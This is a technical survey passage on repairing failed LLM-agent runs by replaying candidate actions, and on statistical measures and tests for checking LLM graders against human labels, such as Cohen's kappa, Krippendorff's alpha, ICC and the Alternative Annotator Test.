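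Testing a repair on the agent that will use it requires a baseline, because small samples can make good repairs look out of date. On τ²-bench, fine-tuning left a 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate unchanged, yet 48% of its old repairs no longer seemed worth making. When the original agent's own rollouts were split in half, the two halves gave conflicting results about repairs just as often.

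### When another model's advice is good enough

A mismatch between models matters less once the step to change has been chosen. In ALFWorld, the same action was usually best for every model at a given step, so the repairs chosen by the 14B model were worth 0.68 to the 7B agent, compared with 0.72 for its own. In WebShop, where good actions differed more between models, the figures were 0.10 and 0.17. So a stronger model can often suggest what to do at a step, but its rollouts are a poor guide to which step to change.

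This also affects benchmarks that use replay to define the decisive step. In the screened ALFWorld runs, the step where a repair most helped the 14B model was also the 7B agent's best step only 32% of the time, while two halves of the 7B agent's own rollouts agreed on the best step 62% of the time. A benchmark that labels steps by replay should name the model that ran the replays.

Written lessons show a similar pattern. *EASE* (Xiong and Tan, 2026) studied curators, small models trained to maintain an agent's collection of reusable instructions. Each curator worked best with the agent it had trained with, and a curator trained with another agent scored 2.3 to 10.0 points lower. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 39.6% of tasks without these instructions, 41.1% with a curator trained for a much larger model, and 50.0% with its own.

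Xiong and Tan then gave a single curator a running summary of the agent's recent behavior, such as how often the environment rejected its actions. This curator reached 55.0% with Qwen3-8B and also had the best average scores with three agents it had never trained with. Replacing the behavioral summary with facts about the model, such as its family and size, recovered less than half of the benefit in most cases.

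Other studies report that lessons transfer well between models. In *SwarmBench* (2026), lessons drawn from GPT-5.4's runs improved four other models in 14 of 16 settings. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), notes by GPT-6 Astra more than doubled Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate at controlling a robot. But Astra never wrote down that it always closed the gripper fully on an object it had lifted, so the weaker models didn't learn to do this.

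These results are compatible with mismatch because they compare a stronger model's lessons with no such lessons, whereas Liao and Liang compared the substitute's choice with the best choice the developer could have made. The 14B model's choices were also far better than nothing. They improved the 7B agent by 0.57 in ALFWorld, compared with 0.12 for random repairs.

### Reading the log instead of running the agent

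A person or an LLM can also choose a repair without running anything. The TravelPlanner experiment compared an LLM's picks with those of a hand-written formula, but in Liao and Liang's experiment, one of the researchers read all 60 failed runs of the 7B agent and chose a repair for each. The researcher was new to ALFWorld and had not seen any rollout results. The work took 4.4 hours, or a little over four minutes per run.

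The person's repairs had an average net gain of 0.335, compared with 0.115 for random choices and 0.822 for repairs selected using the agent's own rollouts. The person marked the information as insufficient in 44 of the 60 runs. Repairs gained an average of 0.66 in the 27 runs where the person happened to choose the same action as the planner, and 0.07 in the other 33.

The researchers also tried screening candidates with an LLM, Qwen3.8-flash, which had read the log. They kept only its first suggestion at each of the three steps. The deployed agent then ran five times from each of these suggestions and five times from each original action. The best suggestion gained 0.270 on average, and the difference from the person's score is well within the margin of error. The screen did poorly because it kept the best candidate in only 22% of runs, and the rollouts did not test the candidates it discarded.

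When the LLM grader, Qwen3.8-flash, reasoned at length and chose a repair outright, it lost 0.53 in the 30 screened ALFWorld runs. Random choice lost 0.75 in the same runs, so the grader avoided about 30% of the loss from choosing at random. The person avoided a similar share in the other set of runs, but the two sets differ too much to compare directly.

The first of the LLM grader's two problems was missing information, because the log of a failed search doesn't show what was in the cupboards the agent never opened. In the gridworld, where everything is visible, the same grader lost only 0.06. When the researchers told it what every container held, its loss in ALFWorld fell from 0.53 to 0.19, and it chose the planner's action in all 30 runs. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) found a similar effect when it trained small agents on an expert model's criticism of their runs. Success fell by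 7.5% on average when the expert could no longer see the reference solution and grading criteria. Shortening the expert's instructions had a much smaller effect.

The second problem was choosing the step. Even with the contents of the containers, the grader picked the best step in only 47% of runs. The choice mattered a lot, since the best available net gain differed by 0.51 on average between the three steps. The right step depends on what the agent will do after the repair, and the log doesn't show this because the logged run went another way. The researchers told the grader which model would continue, but this may not have helped much, since 26 of its 34 choices in the gridworld stayed the same when they removed that information.

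Even the agent can't tell which repair will work by reading its own failed runs. When the 7B model chose repairs this way in ALFWorld, it lost 0.74, about as much as choosing at random. Its rollouts contain information about its behaviour that asking it did not reveal.

Stronger readers can do better on suitable tasks. In Canale and Soulis's back office, the 13 models' repairs raised the agents' success rates by 32 to 51 percentage points. Many of these repairs made the agent open a document or image it had skipped, so the reader only had to notice the omission, not know what the item contained. Picking the best of the 13 suggestions for each run after seeing the results would have brought the success rate to 72.3%, compared with 55.8% for the best single model. Some of that difference is luck, but it suggests that developers should collect and test several suggestions.

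### A few rollouts per candidate

Liao and Liang recommend testing the candidates with a few rollouts of the deployed agent:

1. Restore the failed run at a few different steps.
2. Collect several possible actions at each.
3. Run the deployed agent three to five times from each candidate, and equally often from the original action.
4. Subtract the original action's success rate and choose the repair with the highest net gain.

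An ALFWorld failure with about 21 starting points takes about 64 rollouts at three per starting point, or about 107 at five. If a planner or another reliable source identifies the right action, the developer can keep only that candidate at each step. That leaves three candidates and three original actions, which take 30 rollouts at five each. The table compares these options for the 7B agent's 60 failures.

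| How the repair was chosen | Rollouts per failure | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0.12 |
| LLM names a step and suggests an action | 0 | 0.22 |
| LLM screen | 30 | 0.27 |
| LLM names a step and suggests two actions, tested three times each | 6 | 0.32 |
| Person reads the log | 0 | 0.34 |
| Planner's action at the earliest step | 0 | 0.68 |
| Greedy replay of every candidate | 21 | 0.69 |
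| Planner's action at each step, then five rollouts | 30 | about 0.78 |
| Three rollouts from every starting point | about 64 | 0.80 |
| Five rollouts from every starting point | 107 | 0.82 |

Good candidates matter as much as testing. When an LLM named one step and suggested two actions, testing with six rollouts raised the net gain from 0.22 to 0.32, but always picking the better action would have raised it only to 0.37. How well the planner's shortcut works also depends on the task. In WebShop, the action from the program that knew the target product was the best candidate in only 20% to 29% of runs, and keeping only that action did worse than greedy replay.

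Developers should rank the candidate repairs rather than accept the first that passes. One published rule accepts a repair if it succeeds in two of three replays. That rule lost 0.23 in the screened ALFWorld runs and 0.32 in the gridworld, because some repairs pass by luck and the rule treats all accepted repairs as equally good.

The test also requires an environment the developer can restore. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that five copies restored from the same saved state can match one another and still diverge from the original run, so a developer should compare restored copies with the original, not only with each other. When restoring is impossible, some methods rely on an LLM's judgment instead. *CausalFlow* (2026) re-runs repaired solutions to programming and arithmetic problems, but for web browsing it has an LLM predict whether the repair would have worked. That prediction can be wrong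 in the same ways as any other reading of the log.

### Stronger agents and longer repairs

Liao and Liang repaired only the failures of models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the losses may be larger or smaller for today's best agents, which may also have fewer failures worth repairing. Canale and Soulis tried to collect repeatable failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, which passed 92% of their back-office tasks on the first attempt. In 210 attempts, they found only three cases where the agent failed again in at least one of two fresh attempts. When they replayed its actions in those three runs, it succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. Many of a strong agent's failures may be bad luck, so a developer should rerun each one unchanged before looking for a repair.

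These experiments also don't test repairs that change several steps. Five of the 62 back-office failures were not fixed by any of the 13 models, and Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine independent mistakes that no single action can undo. The person's result is tentative too, because it comes from one newcomer to the environment in a test that Liao and Liang call exploratory. Someone who knew where household objects usually are in ALFWorld might have chosen much better.

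## Measuring agreement between LLM graders and people

The repair experiments could count successes because a program checked how each run ended. A program can't check whether a plan meets the traveller's request for "a relaxed weekend in Lyon". Someone has to read the plan and decide whether, say, four museums in one afternoon is relaxed, and two sensible readers may disagree. Developers therefore check an LLM grader against a reference label, usually the majority verdict of several people who graded the same run.

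The apparent agreement between an LLM grader and people depends heavily on the measure. The same grader can score 0.90 on one measure and 0.43 on another, and a developer can't tell from either score how many of the runs the grader marks as failures are real failures.

### One grader and two failure rates

Suppose people have graded 1,000 runs and failed 200 of them. The LLM grader catches 180 of those failures but also fails 80 good runs. A confusion matrix shows all four combinations:

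| | People fail the run | People pass the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader fails the run | 180 | 80 (false failures) | 260 |
| Grader passes the run | 20 (missed failures) | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The two sides give the same verdict on 900 runs, so raw agreement is 0.90. Part of that would arise even if the grader handed out its verdicts at random. People fail 20% of runs and the grader fails 26%, so by luck alone both would fail 5.2% of runs and both would pass 59.2%, which makes 64.4% together. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the grader achieves:

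κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.900 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644) = 0.72

Of the 260 runs that the grader marks as failures, 80 (31%) are good. A developer who uses all 260 as failure cases would be teaching the agent to treat those 80 good runs as failures.

Now suppose the agent improves and fails only 50 runs in 1,000. The grader still catches 90% of the failures and wrongly fails 10% of the good runs. The last column shows a useless grader that passes everything.

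| | 200 real failures | 50 real failures | 50 real failures, grader passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 180 | 45 | 0 |
| False failures | 80 | 95 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| False failures among runs the grader fails | 31% | 68% | – |

Raw agreement is unchanged, but more than two thirds of the runs marked as failures are now good runs. That would spoil a set of cases to learn from, because an LLM told that a run failed will look for a fault even if there is none. Raw agreement is also higher for the useless grader than for the one that catches 90% of failures.

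The fall in kappa is a useful warning, but the grader has not got worse. Its agreement has dropped from "substantial" to "moderate" on Landis and Koch's 1977 scale only because the agent improved. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) notes that not all researchers accept such thresholds.

### When almost every run passes

Kappa can be hard to interpret when one verdict dominates. In *From Judgments to Issues*, a 2026 study of legal summaries, two sets of scores for the summaries' form matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Yet kappa was −0.11, even in a version that gives credit for near misses. Nearly all the scores had the same value, so the agreement expected by chance was about as high as the observed agreement, and a few mismatches determined kappa.

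Some researchers switch to Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement stays low when one verdict dominates. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question 11.8% of the time, and their agreement was 0.411 by kappa and 0.846 by AC1. But AC1 is a poor guide for collecting failures. In the example above, it rises from 0.85 to 0.88 as the collected cases get worse, and it is 0.95 for the grader that catches nothing.

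Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the share of failures that the grader catches and the share of good runs that it passes. This average doesn't depend on how often the agent fails. It also shows how well a grader can compare two agents, because the sum of the two rates minus 1, called Youden's J, is the fraction of the true difference in failure rates that remains in the grader's results. J is 0.80 for the grader in the example. If one agent fails 20% of its runs and another 5%, this grader marks 26% and 14% as failures, so the true difference of 15 points shrinks to 12. A developer who knows the grader's error rates can correct for this. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing a grader by balanced accuracy found the one that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for raw agreement.

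The best grader for comparing agents may not be the best for collecting failures. Collot and colleagues describe two graders that looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. Grader A caught 63 and raised 133 false alarms, while grader B caught 47 and raised 69. A has the higher balanced accuracy, at 0.81 to 0.75, but 41% of the responses B flagged contained violations, compared with 32% of those A flagged. A developer might prefer B if the flagged cases go straight to an agent, but A if people check them first, because A finds 16 more violations.

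### Scores on a scale

Many graders give scores instead of pass/fail verdicts. Suppose people give four travel plans the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and an LLM gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The LLM puts the plans in exactly the same order but disagrees on every score. The common measures give very different accounts of these eight numbers:

| Measure | Suits | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any verdicts, next to a measure that corrects for chance | 0.00 |
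| Cohen's kappa | Two graders, pass/fail or unordered categories | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | Two graders, ordered scores | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | Two graders, ordered scores where large errors matter most | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | Any number of graders, some labels missing | 0.71 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | Numerical scores from one grader or a panel | 0.77 |
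| Pearson and Spearman correlation | Comparing relative scores or rankings | 1.00 |

Weighted kappa penalises a disagreement by its size. A two-point difference counts twice as much as a one-point difference with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average penalty to the penalty expected by chance. Quadratic weights penalise near misses relatively lightly, so kappa can be 0.71 even when the graders disagree on all four items.

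Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). The developer chooses how to count a disagreement, so alpha works for categories, ordered scores and numbers. It also works when each person has graded only some of the runs, as often happens with paid annotators. For two graders giving pass/fail verdicts, alpha is close to kappa.

Intraclass correlation (ICC) divides the variation in scores into three parts:

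ICC = variation between runs / (variation between runs + variation between graders + noise)

For the four plans, this is 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.50 + 0) = 0.77. The 0.50 arises because the LLM consistently scores one point higher. Another version of the coefficient ignores differences in leniency and would give 1.00, so a developer has to state which version they used, and also whether the figure describes a single grader or an average. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for one annotator's grade was 0.571, but the ICC for the panel's mean grade was 0.802, because averaging partly cancels out differences between individual graders.

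Correlation doesn't measure whether an LLM grades more leniently than people do. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their order. Correlation is fine for ranking three versions of an agent, provided the grader is equally lenient to all of them. But if a plan needs a 4 to pass, a lenient LLM can pass plans that people would fail, even when its scores correlate strongly with theirs.

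In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists with known correct verdicts. Its totals correlated with the correct totals at 0.921, but nearly all its errors made scores too high. It credited 10.4% of the points that were missing from the answers and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

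Comparing correlation with alpha can show how graders disagree. High correlation but low alpha points to a difference in leniency, which a different pass mark may fix. If both are low, the graders disagree about which runs are better. That was the case in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, where three LLMs graded the same 200 samples. Alpha was as low as 0.42 on one metric, and the rank correlations were nearly identical to the alphas.

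*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of measure to screen 54 LLMs. Three experts and each LLM were given the correct answers and scored 1,994 responses as wrong, partly right or right. In the first step, 36 LLMs reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. The second step compared each LLM's kappa with the agreement between experts, which averaged 0.801, and 27 of them passed. So a quarter of the LLMs that passed on correlation failed when their actual scores had to match the experts'. Grading against a correct answer is easier than judging whether a weekend is relaxed, so the high kappas may not carry over to that kind of judgment.

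### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

The largest comparison comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, who collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLMs. The graders had to pick the better of two responses on three benchmarks:

- **MT-Bench** has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot conversations. People chose the one they preferred or called a tie.
- **JudgeBench** has 350 comparisons in areas such as mathematics and coding, where one response is objectively correct.
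- **RewardBench** has 2,981 pairs with one chosen and one rejected response.

On MT-Bench, the best graders agreed with people about 85% of the time, but their kappas were about 0.48 to 0.51. Across all 21 graders, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well LLMs can grade, and recommend reporting kappa or alpha as the main measure.

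Chance agreement, which they give as the explanation for the gap, would not reduce 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.48 if the labels were balanced. With three balanced labels (first response, second response, tie), two graders would agree a third of the time by chance, so kappa would be (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. With two balanced labels, they would agree half the time by chance, and kappa would be 0.70.

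More likely, the two figures cover different comparisons. The raw agreement leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Suppose people call a tie in a fifth of comparisons and the grader never does. If the grader matches people on 85% of the rest, it matches them on 68% of all comparisons, and kappa is 0.47.

This can be tested on the other two benchmarks. When two labels are equally common, correcting for chance should lower the agreement score by the share of disagreements, so a score of 85% should fall by 15 points. The table compares this predicted drop with the average drop for the 21 graders.

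| Benchmark | Average raw agreement | Gap predicted from chance | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83% | 17 points | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 21 points | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 91% | 9 points | 10 points |

Chance explains nearly all of the gap on the two benchmarks where every pair has a winner, but less than half of it on MT-Bench, where people could rate a pair as a tie.

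Older results from MT-Bench fit this too. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, published agreement both ways when they introduced the benchmark. These are their figures for the first turn of each conversation, with kappa calculated for a chance level of one third:

| | Ties left out | Ties counted | Approximate kappa with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
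| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% | 0.49 |
| Two people | 81% | 63% | 0.45 |

As the second row shows, a kappa of 0.48 is no worse than two people achieve on the same task. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found an alpha of 0.478 between people on 761 of the MT-Bench comparisons, and alphas from 0.239 to 0.426 between people and four LLMs. The low figures therefore reflect the difficulty of agreeing on a tie as much as the quality of the graders.

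LLMs and people use ties differently. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions, and much of its disagreement with people came from picking a winner where they saw a tie. How researchers count ties can greatly change the measured agreement. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), which compared generated interviews, two LLM graders agreed on 30.5% of cases under a strict count and on 86.5% when a tie by either one counted as agreement. The same problem arises when a grader of agents may answer "partly successful" or "Unknown".

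### A good grader on one task can be poor on another

The ranking of the 21 graders varied widely between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, where its kappa was 0.283, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th on MT-Bench to fifth on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 was in the top three on two and fourth on RewardBench.

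Some of this movement means little, because many of the graders in the middle are practically level on MT-Bench. All the kappas there lie between 0.376 and 0.511, and with 2,391 comparisons each has a margin of error of roughly ±0.03. On JudgeBench the kappas range from 0.271 to 0.875, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A grader can apparently predict well which answer people will like and still be poor at telling which one is correct.

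Mixtral 8x22B had the highest kappa listed in *Judge's Verdict*, 0.813, slightly above the agreement between experts, but it came last on JudgeBench. This may be because *Judge's Verdict* gave the grader the correct answers, while on JudgeBench the grader had to work them out. Someone grading travel plans would still need to test the grader on travel plans.

Norman and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2026 and turned off or limited the models' extended reasoning where they could. Newer graders with unrestricted reasoning may do better, particularly on JudgeBench.

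### Stable graders and biased graders

A grader can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. Norman and colleagues showed graders each MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured how far the win rate of the response shown first was from 50%. The gap was 19 points for Qwen 3 8B and 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though these were the two most stable graders, with alphas of 0.992 and 0.988 between repeated runs. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less stable (0.958), but its gap was only 0.4 points.

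The order in which a grader sees two responses matters more when the choice between them is hard. Swapping the responses changed Llama 3.3 70B's verdict on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 25.3% of JudgeBench pairs. The strongest graders did not show this increase. Claude Opus 4.6's verdict changed on 3.8% of MT-Bench pairs and 2.2% of JudgeBench pairs. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found much larger effects with pairs of very similar answers, where GPT-4 kept its verdict after a swap only 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. Their remedy was to ask twice, once in each order, and count a win only if both verdicts agree. This removes the advantage of going first but turns every inconsistent verdict into a tie, which affects the agreement figures.

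How consistently a grader repeats its verdicts depends on its settings. Norman and colleagues set the randomness to zero, whereas Haldar and Hockenmaier left it on and ran three open models three times each. Even the most stable model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench comparisons. On a test of whether summaries were faithful to their sources, turning the randomness off lowered the graders' balanced accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, while taking the majority verdict of three runs with randomness on raised it by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

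Norman and colleagues also found almost no preference for longer answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 graders. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because longer answers are often better, and a fair grader should then prefer them somewhat more often. A better test changes only the length. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 21 times out of 23, and GPT-4 did so twice. A developer can test a grader the same way by repeating the contents of an agent's closing message in other words and checking whether the grade goes up.

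### The grading scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the range of the scale affects agreement. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They could use fractions on all three scales, so only the range differed. The researchers compared the students' average score for each item with the LLMs' average.

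| Scale | ICC, all items | ICC, MT-Bench | ICC, sentence similarity | Average difference, share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.517 | 0.905 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.570 | 0.878 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.470 | 0.928 | 11.5% |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and is a reasonable default. But with 150 items, an ICC of 0.853 has a margin of error of around 0.05, so the 0–5 scale's lead over 0–100 could easily be chance. The best scale also varied by benchmark. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench, and 0–100 did best on sentence similarity, where the grader judges how close two sentences are in meaning. The choice of LLM mattered far more than the choice of scale. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o by itself reached an ICC of 0.816, while Mistral 7B reached only 0.596.

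The LLMs' scores were closer to the students' on MT-Bench than on sentence similarity, despite the low figures for MT-Bench. The average difference was 8.5% of the 0–5 scale on MT-Bench and 10.2% on sentence similarity. ICC compares errors with the differences between items, so it falls when the items all have similar scores. Alpha and correlation do the same. If a developer tests a grader on a mix of excellent and terrible runs, its agreement figures will be higher than on the middling runs where they need its help.

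Zhu tested KR-20, a reliability measure for checklists that requires no reference labels. It was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so a perfect grader would have scored almost the same. In simulations that held the grader's error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how varied the answers were. KR-20 therefore depends at least as much on the test as on the grader, and a developer who wants to know how often the grader is wrong needs labels from people.

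### What to report

For pass/fail verdicts, the confusion matrix is the most useful thing to publish because readers can calculate the other measures from it. It should be accompanied by the failure rate expected in real use. If the sample contains 20% failures because someone collected extra ones, but the deployed agent fails 5% of the time, the developer should recalculate the share of false failures using the 5% rate. With a rubric, each criterion needs its own matrix. In Zhu's study, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those five would be an obvious first step.

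For scores, a developer should report the average difference in points along with alpha or ICC, so that readers can tell a lenient grader from one that ranks the runs differently. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) argues for reporting raw agreement alongside chance-corrected measures, because alpha and kappa can be low when most runs get the same label, even if graders rarely disagree.

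An LLM's agreement with people should be reported next to the agreement between people, calculated on the same runs, with the same measure and the same treatment of ties. A kappa of 0.48 is about as high as people reach with each other on MT-Bench, but it would be a poor result on the answers in *Judge's Verdict*, where people reach 0.80. Deciding whether an LLM that matches people this well can replace a person requires a separate statistical test. High agreement between people doesn't prove that they are right. James points out that it can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines, such as a rubric that counts any plan with a free evening as relaxed.

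Runs without a usable verdict also need to be reported. The program couldn't read the output of Zhu's grader for 30 of 210 answers, all from three of the 15 questions. Two of those questions are missing from the results entirely, so the published error rate doesn't cover them.

Finally, each rate needs an interval. In the first example, the grader caught 180 of 200 failures, which puts its true catch rate between about 85% and 93%. If people had graded only 100 runs and the grader had caught 18 of 20 failures, the rate would still be 90%, but the interval would be about 70% to 97%. The intervals should be wider if the sample includes many runs of the same task, because a grader that misreads one is likely to misread the others. The number of failures, not the number of runs, limits the precision of the catch rate. If the agent fails 5% of the time, people have to grade about 400 randomly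 chosen runs to find 20 failures, and about 4,000 to find 200.

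## Testing whether an LLM grader may replace a person

A developer who has measured a grader's kappa still has to decide whether it is high enough. No fixed threshold can settle this, because people would often miss it too. Suppose two people each grade 90% of runs correctly and make their mistakes independently. If half of the runs are failures, their kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are failures, it is 0.25. An equally accurate LLM whose mistakes were also independent would get the same kappa with either person, so a developer who required 0.8 would reject the LLM in both cases.

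Comparing the LLM with the majority verdict of the three people favors the people, because each person's own vote helps to form that verdict. Each person matches the majority on 91% of runs, while the LLM, which is equally accurate but has no vote, matches it on only 88%.

Many researchers therefore compare the LLM's agreement with people to the agreement between people. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) treats its kappas for these, 0.71 and 0.76, as approximately equal. Han and colleagues calculated how many standard deviations an LLM's kappa lay from the human average. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), LLM graders had kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 with the combined labels of five experts, within the range for pairs of experts on every question. But on one question that range ran from 0.62 to 0.88, so a much worse grader would also have fallen within it. Using combined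 labels also raises the LLM's kappa, because they contain less individual noise than one expert's labels.

Deciding whether an LLM can replace a person requires a test that puts the burden of proof on the LLM. A non-inferiority test does this by assuming that the LLM is worse than a person by more than a set margin, and the LLM passes only if the data make that implausible. An ordinary significance test assumes that the two don't differ, and on ten runs it would find no significant difference between a person and almost any grader.

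### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test of this kind. It needs at least three people who have graded the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them:

1. Set one person aside, say Ana.
2. For each item, find the share of the other people who agree with Ana and the share who agree with the LLM. For scores on a scale, use the distance from the others' scores.
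3. Count how often the LLM fits the others at least as well as Ana does, and how often Ana fits them at least as well as the LLM does. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract the margin from Ana's result and test whether the LLM's result is significantly higher than what remains. If so, the LLM wins against Ana.
5. Do the same for every other person, with a correction for running several tests.
6. Pass the LLM if it wins against at least half of the people. With three people, it has to win against two.

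Suppose Ana and two colleagues grade 100 travel plans. Ana's grade is closer to her colleagues' grades than the LLM's is on 12 plans, the LLM's is closer on 8, and the two tie on 80. Ties count for both, so Ana scores 92% and the LLM scores 88%. With a margin of 15 points, the LLM's score has to be significantly above 77%, and it is (p ≈ 0.008). With a margin of 10 points, the threshold rises to 82%, and 100 plans are too few to show that 88% is significantly above it (p ≈ 0.09).

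Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.20 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.10 for crowd workers. The margin reflects how much time and money the LLM saves, so it is largest when the LLM is compared with the most reliable people. Researchers may choose another value if they can justify it, for instance by the harm a wrong verdict would do. They should choose it before seeing the results, because the margin can decide whether the LLM passes. In the original experiments, nearly every LLM passed with margins above 0.30 and failed with margins below 0.05.

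Those experiments used six LLMs from 2024, all since surpassed by newer models, but they also showed that an LLM grader can pass on one question and fail on another about the same item. When grading images of skin lesions, every LLM that could read images passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape. A developer whose rubric covers cost, convenience and communication should therefore test the grader on each criterion separately.

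Researchers now use the test to justify LLM graders in their own papers. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 items for each of two tasks, and the LLM graders won against two of them on one task and all three on the other. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), an LLM won against all three people on 58 items, although its average kappa with them was only 0.44, which is too low to meet many fixed thresholds.

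### A grader that passes every run

The standard version of the test can approve a useless grader when failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails 5 of 100 runs and three people grade every run correctly. A grader that marks every run as a success catches none of the failures, but it ties with each person on 95 runs and loses on five. It scores 95% and each person scores 100%, a gap small enough for the grader to pass the test even with a margin of 0.10.

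Calderon and colleagues describe this problem and correct for it by weighting each run in inverse proportion to how common its majority label is. The five failures together then count as much as the 95 good runs, so the useless grader's result falls to 50% and the grader fails the test. But five runs now carry half the weight, and by the paper's formula, the weighted sample of 100 gives only as much information as about 19 equally weighted runs. A developer whose agent seldom fails should use the correction and have people grade extra failures.

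### The Statistical Turing Test

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) compares whole panels of graders instead of individuals. Its Statistical Turing Test replaces each person in turn with the LLM and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha for the panel. The LLM passes if alpha neither rises nor falls by more than a set margin. The margin is the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people, multiplied by a fraction the researcher chooses. The test requires at least 80 items and four people.

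GPT-4o mini passed when it rated films from 1 to 5 (p = 0.004) but failed when it judged whether political statements were true (p = 0.155). Adding the LLM to the panel hardly changed alpha, which stayed at 0.199 for the films and went from 0.098 to 0.100 for the statements. The result for the statements is hard to interpret because people agreed so little about them, and random labels came closer to passing (p = 0.092) than the LLM did.

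Because the test works in both directions, an LLM can also fail by raising the agreement. That makes sense for a study of how opinions vary, because an overly consistent grader would hide some of the variation. But a developer who wants reliable verdicts has no reason to reject a grader for raising the agreement.

### AltRA-Test

Both tests need the same people to grade many items, which is often impractical. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each compared ten pairs of texts. Ten pairs were far too few to test the LLM against each person separately, so the paper reports only how often the LLM did at least as well as the person it was compared with.

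AltRA-Test, which Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, introduced in November, doesn't need to know who graded what. It needs only three or more human labels per item:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, as many as there are in the set. The same item can come up more than once.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human labels at random.
3. Make a copy of these labels in which the LLM's label replaces one of the three.
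4. Calculate alpha for the human panel and for the mixed panel, and subtract the first from the second.
5. Add the margin to the difference.
6. Repeat the procedure a few hundred times. The LLM passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin depends on how much people disagree:

margin = c × (3 / k) × (1 − alpha of the human panel)

Here k is the number of labels per item in the panel, and c is the increase in disagreement the developer will accept in a panel of three. Omar and colleagues recommend c = 0.1, or 10%. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60 and three labels per item, the margin is 0.1 × 1 × 0.40 = 0.04. The mixed panel's alpha may therefore fall to just above 0.56.

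| Alpha of the mixed panel | Change | Change plus margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | −0.02 | +0.02 | Depends on the uncertainty |
| 0.54 | −0.06 | −0.02 | Fails |

At 0.58, the LLM passes if the repetitions vary little. It passes with a standard deviation of 0.01, which puts the 5th percentile of the results at about +0.004, but fails with a standard deviation of 0.02, which puts it at about −0.013. Grading four times as many items would roughly halve the standard deviation.

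The margin would be 0.01 if people had an alpha of 0.90, and 0.08 if they had an alpha of 0.20. It also shrinks for larger panels, because replacing one label affects them less.

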